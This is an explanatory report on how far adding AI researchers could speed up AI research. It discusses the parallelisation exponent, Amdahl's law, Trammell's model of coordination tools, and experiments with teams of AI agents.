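Much therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, one participant imagined that the world's computing power had grown as it did, but nobody could run an experiment larger than AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. The participant thought the extra chips would probably have stopped helping, because there wouldn't have been enough people to plan so many small experiments. Another participant doubted this, because researchers could have used the chips to search automatically through huge numbers of small variations.

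Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They conclude that if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, the limited data rule out an intelligence explosion from software alone, but that nobody knows whether experiments do need this. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might learn to do it better.

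Epoch AI argues that more analysis of existing records won't answer such questions and that the debate needs experiments. Paper counts miss ideas from neighbouring fields. For instance, the residual connections used in language models owe much to work in computer vision. Figures from a single company miss what it learns from universities. The usual equation was made for economies whose research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation might multiply them by orders of magnitude within a few years.

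One of its proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Random allocation would keep the results from being skewed by promising projects, which tend to attract more chips. Varying team size as well could separate the two losses that a low exponent combines. If a larger team achieves little more on the same chips but much more when its compute grows in proportion, chips were the constraint. If it achieves little more even with the extra compute, the researchers were probably getting in each other's way.

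Epoch AI also proposes taking algorithms that work in small training runs and testing them in larger ones. It admits that few organisations can afford to do this at the frontier, where a test costs as much as a frontier training run. The companies that can afford it also hold the spending records that outside researchers lack. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring them to report it.

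## Whether one exponent can hold for millions of AI researchers

If the parallelisation exponent, λ, is constant and above 0, a laboratory can reach any research speed by adding enough researchers. To finish a year's research in a day, it needs about 4,600 times as many researchers if λ is 0.7, and about 2.5 million times as many if λ is 0.4.

No human laboratory has ever grown that much, but an AI workforce might. Chan and colleagues estimate how many researchers OpenAI's AI systems could match once they reach expert level. The company's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tests, systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that expert-level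 systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

Some of that work would come from AI systems thinking faster than people, so the number of separate researchers could be smaller. But suppose a company with 4,000 researchers gained 20 million more working at human speed. With λ at 0.7 and no shortage of chips, it would do more than a year's research every day. A single leading training run can now take three months or longer. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual equations may not apply to such a large workforce, because people have to solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited.

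### When part of the work can't be divided

Computer engineers have a standard formula for the limits of parallel work, called Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can be divided among N workers and the rest can't be divided at all, then

speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/N)

As N grows, f/N shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). If 90% of the work can be divided, the speed-up can never exceed ten times. Vivek Kale's textbook *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (2019) gives the example of a program that is 99% divisible but runs only 50 times as fast on 100 machines.

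The same formula works when AI speeds up part of a job instead of dividing it. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies it to scientific progress. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job is only about 65% faster.

The table compares Amdahl's law with a constant exponent. Each entry is the speed-up from the enlarged workforce.

| Increase in researchers | 90% divisible | 99% divisible | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 |
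|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91 | 16 | 126 |
| 1 million times | 10 | 100 | 251 | about 16,000 |

If 90% of the work can be divided among researchers, having ten times as many speeds it up about fivefold, nearly the same as with λ at 0.7. Nobody could tell from a growing laboratory's ordinary records which rule applies. With a million times as many researchers, the speed-up is about tenfold under the first rule and about 16,000-fold with λ at 0.7.

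If Amdahl's law were true, an economist who assumed a constant exponent would estimate a different exponent at each workforce size. For work that is 90% divisible, the exponent for a small increase in staff is 0.9 at the original size, 0.47 when the workforce is ten times larger, 0.08 at a hundred times and 0.009 at a thousand times.

Amdahl's law is too rigid to describe research accurately, and Duraisamy calls his own analysis simplistic. The law assumes that the indivisible part of a job stays the same, but a laboratory can reorganise its work or invent tools that let more people contribute at once. Faster researchers can also shorten the indivisible part, to the extent that it consists of thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

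### Tools that let more researchers work at once

Trammell proposed a model in July 2026 in which the ceiling can rise. He accepts that there is a limit to how many researchers a laboratory can use at any given time, but the limit depends on technology. His argument goes as follows:

1. Additional researchers speed up progress only if the laboratory can divide the work into different useful tasks, carry them out at the same time and combine the results.
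2. The tools available at any moment limit how much work the laboratory can divide up in this way. Trammell calls these tools parallelisation technology. An accurate simulator of a production line, for instance, would let engineers test many changes at once, and Anthropic's "agent teams" let a single project use more AI systems at once.
3. The effective amount of research therefore depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers and their equipment or the technology for using them in parallel.
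4. Improving parallelisation technology is itself a research problem, and it faces the same limits.
5. Until now, most fields have run short of researchers before they ran short of ways to use them. If automation makes researchers abundant very quickly, the second shortage may become the important one.

The claim about history has the least support, since Trammell offers it as his impression. If it is wrong for some fields, the low estimates of λ from human research may partly reflect how slowly those fields improved their tools. If so, better tools could raise λ.

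In terms of the idea production function, his proposal amounts to

(dA/dt)/A = θ·min(L, P)^λ·A^(−β)

where P is the number of researchers that current tools can usefully occupy, and min(L, P) is the smaller of L and P. Suppose that λ is 0.7 and that a laboratory's tools could usefully occupy 100 times its present staff. If automation gives it 5,000 times as many researchers, the pace of research rises 25-fold instead of nearly 390-fold. The other 98% of the AI researchers add nothing until the tools improve.

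The real limit is probably less abrupt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers could take on the most divisible tasks first, leaving tasks that are harder and harder to divide. The exponent would then fall gradually as the population grew, and the last million researchers would still contribute a little.

An AI laboratory can't get around the limit by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell illustrates this with a model that has 10 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible versions of the model. With today's technology, storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better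 when they know how earlier ones turned out.

### Three possible outcomes

Whether the software feedback loop still accelerates depends on how quickly parallelisation technology improves. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles whenever the software level, A, doubles, and P grows in proportion to A^η. With each doubling of A, P doubles if η (eta) is 1 but grows by only 41% if η is 0.5. When P is scarcer than AI researchers, the growth rate of software is proportional to A^(ηλ − β).

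With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the returns to research, r, are 1.4, and Trammell's three cases look like this:

- **The usual explosion.** If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. In the example, η is 1 or more, and the growth rate eventually rises by 15% with each doubling of software.
- **A slower explosion.** If the technology improves more slowly than that, but faster than steady growth requires, progress still accelerates. With η at 0.8, the growth rate rises by 4% with each doubling.
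- **No lasting acceleration.** If the technology improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising. In the example, this happens when η is about 0.71.

If η were lower still, growth would slow down. At 0.5, the rate would fall by about 10% with each doubling.

All these outcomes are compatible with the same value of r. That weakens the usual argument for an explosion, which Forethought and others base on evidence that software has improved faster than research effort has grown. If r is below 1, more AI copies on a fixed stock of chips won't produce lasting acceleration in either Trammell's model or the standard one. If r is above 1, forecasters also need to know how much progress a laboratory gets from research into parallelisation technology. Past growth rates can therefore provide stronger evidence against an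 explosion than for one.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially as a guide to when it will happen. His limit applies only to the number of researchers, and he accepts that AI systems could speed up research by becoming more intelligent or by choosing better experiments. But in most models of the feedback loop, most of the acceleration comes from growth in the number of researchers.

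Nobody has estimated P or η for an AI laboratory. If current tools could coordinate a billion AI researchers, the limit wouldn't matter for years, but if they could coordinate only ten thousand, it would matter as soon as automation began.

### Would AI researchers lose less than people?

AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people, since they need almost no training and can share their records directly. Trammell points out that they are also unlikely to leave and start a rival company, and in some economic models this alone would make technology advance much faster. But the jump he expects in useful team size would happen only once, with the switch to AI, while the number of AI researchers could keep growing.

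Copying an AI system doesn't add new ideas. Suppose there are 1,000 promising experiments to try next, and each copy independently picks one at random. A hundred copies will try about 95 different experiments, a thousand will try about 630, and ten thousand will try practically all of them. Good coordination would let a thousand copies try all 1,000, but in either case more copies would achieve nothing until new results suggested new experiments.

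In practice the copies tend to prefer the same experiments because they have the same training, so their choices aren't random. Letting them talk to each other can make this worse. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) cites studies that found that AI agents conform more when the majority is larger, that teams settle on compromises worse than their best member's answer, and that interaction narrows the range of ideas. In the paper's own experiments, many small teams did better than one big team with the same budget.

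AI copies share the same background, which makes them easy to coordinate but also likely to think alike, at least until developers learn to train more varied teams.

Even if every copy had original ideas, some of the gain from adding AI researchers would still be lost, because they would have to wait for training runs and rival companies would presumably duplicate each other's work in secret.

The penalty may well be milder for the first few thousand AI researchers than for a human workforce of the same size, since the AIs would avoid much of the recruitment, training and meetings that humans need. The case for a milder penalty is much weaker for the millionth AI researcher, because the chance of repeating another researcher's idea grows with the number of copies. If this is right, a constant exponent will be least accurate for the very large workforces that interest forecasters most.

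### Experiments with teams of AI agents

By late 2026, researchers had begun to measure how progress on a fixed task depends on the number of AI agents. *Agensh* (2026) reports the largest of these experiments, in which up to 1,024 agents, all running the same AI model, tried to reproduce existing software within six hours. One target was pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. A single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024.

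The first 128-fold increase in agents therefore added about 2.4 percentage points per doubling, and the next eightfold increase added about 1.4. This drop could reflect a falling exponent, but the remaining tests may also have been harder to pass, which would belong in β rather than λ.

Comparing how long different teams took to reach the same score avoids that problem. Eight agents first passed 30% of the pandoc tests at the 90-minute check, 32 agents at the 60-minute check and 128 agents at the 30-minute check. The work went three times as fast with 16 times as many agents, which corresponds to a λ of 0.4. The timing is rough, though. If the checks were half an hour apart, 128 agents might have reached 30% after ten minutes and eight agents after 80 minutes, which would give a λ of 0.75.

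*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained an AI model to work in a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, and they coordinate through a message board and shared files. Across 12 tests, the organisations scored about as well as a single agent that produced the same amount of text, but took about a third of the time. If all nine agents took part, that speedup corresponds to a λ of 0.5.

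On one set of long tasks, the organisations at first progressed more slowly than a single agent while they hired and planned. Those with two or four specialists overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test.

The values of 0.4 and 0.5 are close to forecasters' guesses for AI research, but that may be a coincidence. Reproducing pandoc is easier to divide up than research, because the finished program already exists and tests show whether each part works. Zarov and colleagues found that their organisations did best on knowledge work that agents could divide between them, but didn't help with programming tests. The organisations had at most nine agents, too few to show what happens with thousands.

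*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) includes a task closer to AI research, in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model. Four agents working in parallel did no better than one. On a programming-contest problem, four agents raised the average best score by 21%, but their average best score rose by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Communication didn't prevent progress from levelling off, but having agents discard their working history and start afresh did help. This suggests that some of the loss came from agents getting stuck in old ideas.

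A single agent can sometimes do well with more chips. SkyPilot, which makes software for running computing jobs, gave one agent 16 chips for a similar language-model task. The agent reached its best result in about 8 hours, compared with about 72 in a simulation of the same work done one experiment at a time. A ninefold speed-up from 16 times as many chips corresponds to an exponent of about 0.8. But like the chess estimate, this exponent measures the returns to running more experiments at once. The experiments were all run by one researcher, which could see every result and had no colleagues whose work it might duplicate. SkyPilot also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells this kind of service.

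Much larger groups of agents already work together on real research. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI used around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. This shows that a developer can find a use for so many agents. But without a comparison group of 1,000, we can't tell how much the other 9,000 helped.

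### How much better organisation helps

Several of these experiments support Trammell's claim that the number of useful researchers depends on the tools for coordinating them. When Zarov and colleagues put two other AI models into the same organisation without training them for it, the models' scores fell on 12 of 16 tests. The trained model did better in an organisation than alone on 12 of 16. During training, its organisations developed a hierarchy, and the share of specialists hired as team leaders rose from 1% to 11%. Members also reviewed each other's work more often.

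An organisation produces more text than an agent working normally, and a single agent allowed to produce as much text achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain in quality. Working in parallel mainly saved time, which is the benefit λ is supposed to measure.

AI agents that share everything don't always do better than agents working independently. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compares three ways of organising agents to make programs run faster on AI chips. Some agents worked independently, some shared their results, and some shared results and also had specialised roles. The programs written with sharing and specialised roles took 2% to 28% less time to run than those from independent work, and 1% to 34% less than those from sharing alone. Sharing alone must have done worse than independent work in at least one case, because the 34% gap is larger than any gap with independent work.

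In software engineering, much of the efficiency lost by adding agents comes from conflicting changes to the same files. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that resolves each conflict as it arises instead of leaving them all to the end. As the system used more agents, its cost rose from $199 to $429, while its total running time stayed roughly constant. Each percentage point of score cost $5 to $6 throughout, so the score roughly doubled as spending slightly more than doubled. There was almost no parallelisation penalty over this small range.

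*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a less favourable pattern in web development. As agents were added, efficiency, measured by how much text they had to produce, improved at first, then levelled off and finally got worse. The paper attributes the decline to growing coordination overhead, and adds that the way agents organise their interactions matters as well as their number.

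Better methods can evidently raise the ceiling, but these experiments don't show how quickly it will rise. To choose between Trammell's three cases, a forecaster would need to know whether a laboratory whose software is twice as good can usefully coordinate twice as many researchers, or only 10% more. So far, researchers have compared coordination methods while holding the AI model fixed, or trained one model to coordinate better. They haven't tracked how the best achievable team size changes from one generation of AI to the next.

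### More code, but not many more releases

Evidence from ordinary software development also suggests that a large increase in activity can produce a small increase in results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

The extra activity came from developers producing more code with AI's help, so it doesn't show what happens when more developers work side by side. Treating the 2.8-fold rise in activity as input and the 1.3-fold rise in releases as output would give a λ of about 0.25, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of adding developers. Developers also have to decide what to build, check it and prepare it for users before they can release it.

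Amdahl's law is a better fit. If coding were about 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made only that part 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by 30% without any loss from parallel work. The number of releases is also a poor measure of technical progress, because a release may contain anything from a major improvement to a corrected spelling mistake. The finding is a good reason not to equate lines of code with research, but it helps little in choosing λ.

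### How to measure the exponent directly

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed period. He suggests the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Researchers could see the group size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. They could then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see how much that size increases.

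The experiment has to distinguish crowding from rising difficulty, which is harder if every group works for the same fixed period. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1, and one agent improves training efficiency by 10% in that period. A thousand agents would start 126 times as fast but soon use up the easier improvements. They would finish with efficiency about 13.6 times its original level. That is only 27 times as much progress, measured in doublings, and a researcher who ignored the rising difficulty would infer a λ of 0.48. Timing how long each group takes to reach the same modest improvement would avoid this error.

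Every group should therefore start from the same program and use the same AI model. Each agent should run at the same speed regardless of group size, since a thousand agents on crowded chips might each run more slowly. The researchers should keep the coordination tools the same while they change the number of agents, and vary the tools separately. Each group size needs several runs because agents are sometimes lucky.

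Researchers should also run the experiment both with a fixed total number of chips and with a fixed number per agent, so that they don't mistake a shortage of chips for a parallelisation penalty.

Much of the groundwork for Trammell's experiment already exists. METR (2026) estimates that a further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, which provides a standard for comparing AI teams with people. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 AI models made 153 attempts at a version of the speedrun, some lasting eight days. Trammell's experiment would instead keep one model and vary the number of agents.

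He also suggests studying how people and AI agents have improved NanoGPT. If most of the improvements work independently, different teams could have discovered them at the same time. If each works only with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger workforce would have saved less time. METR has already used the contest's history to compare AI agents' contributions with human progress. Researchers could also use it to test whether the order mattered, by adding later improvements one at a time to an early version of the program and seeing which still help.

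Neither approach would settle how many researchers a leading laboratory could use. A NanoGPT training run takes minutes, so agents can test an idea and build on the result many times a day. Agents working on a system that takes three months to train would have far fewer chances to learn from one another's results.
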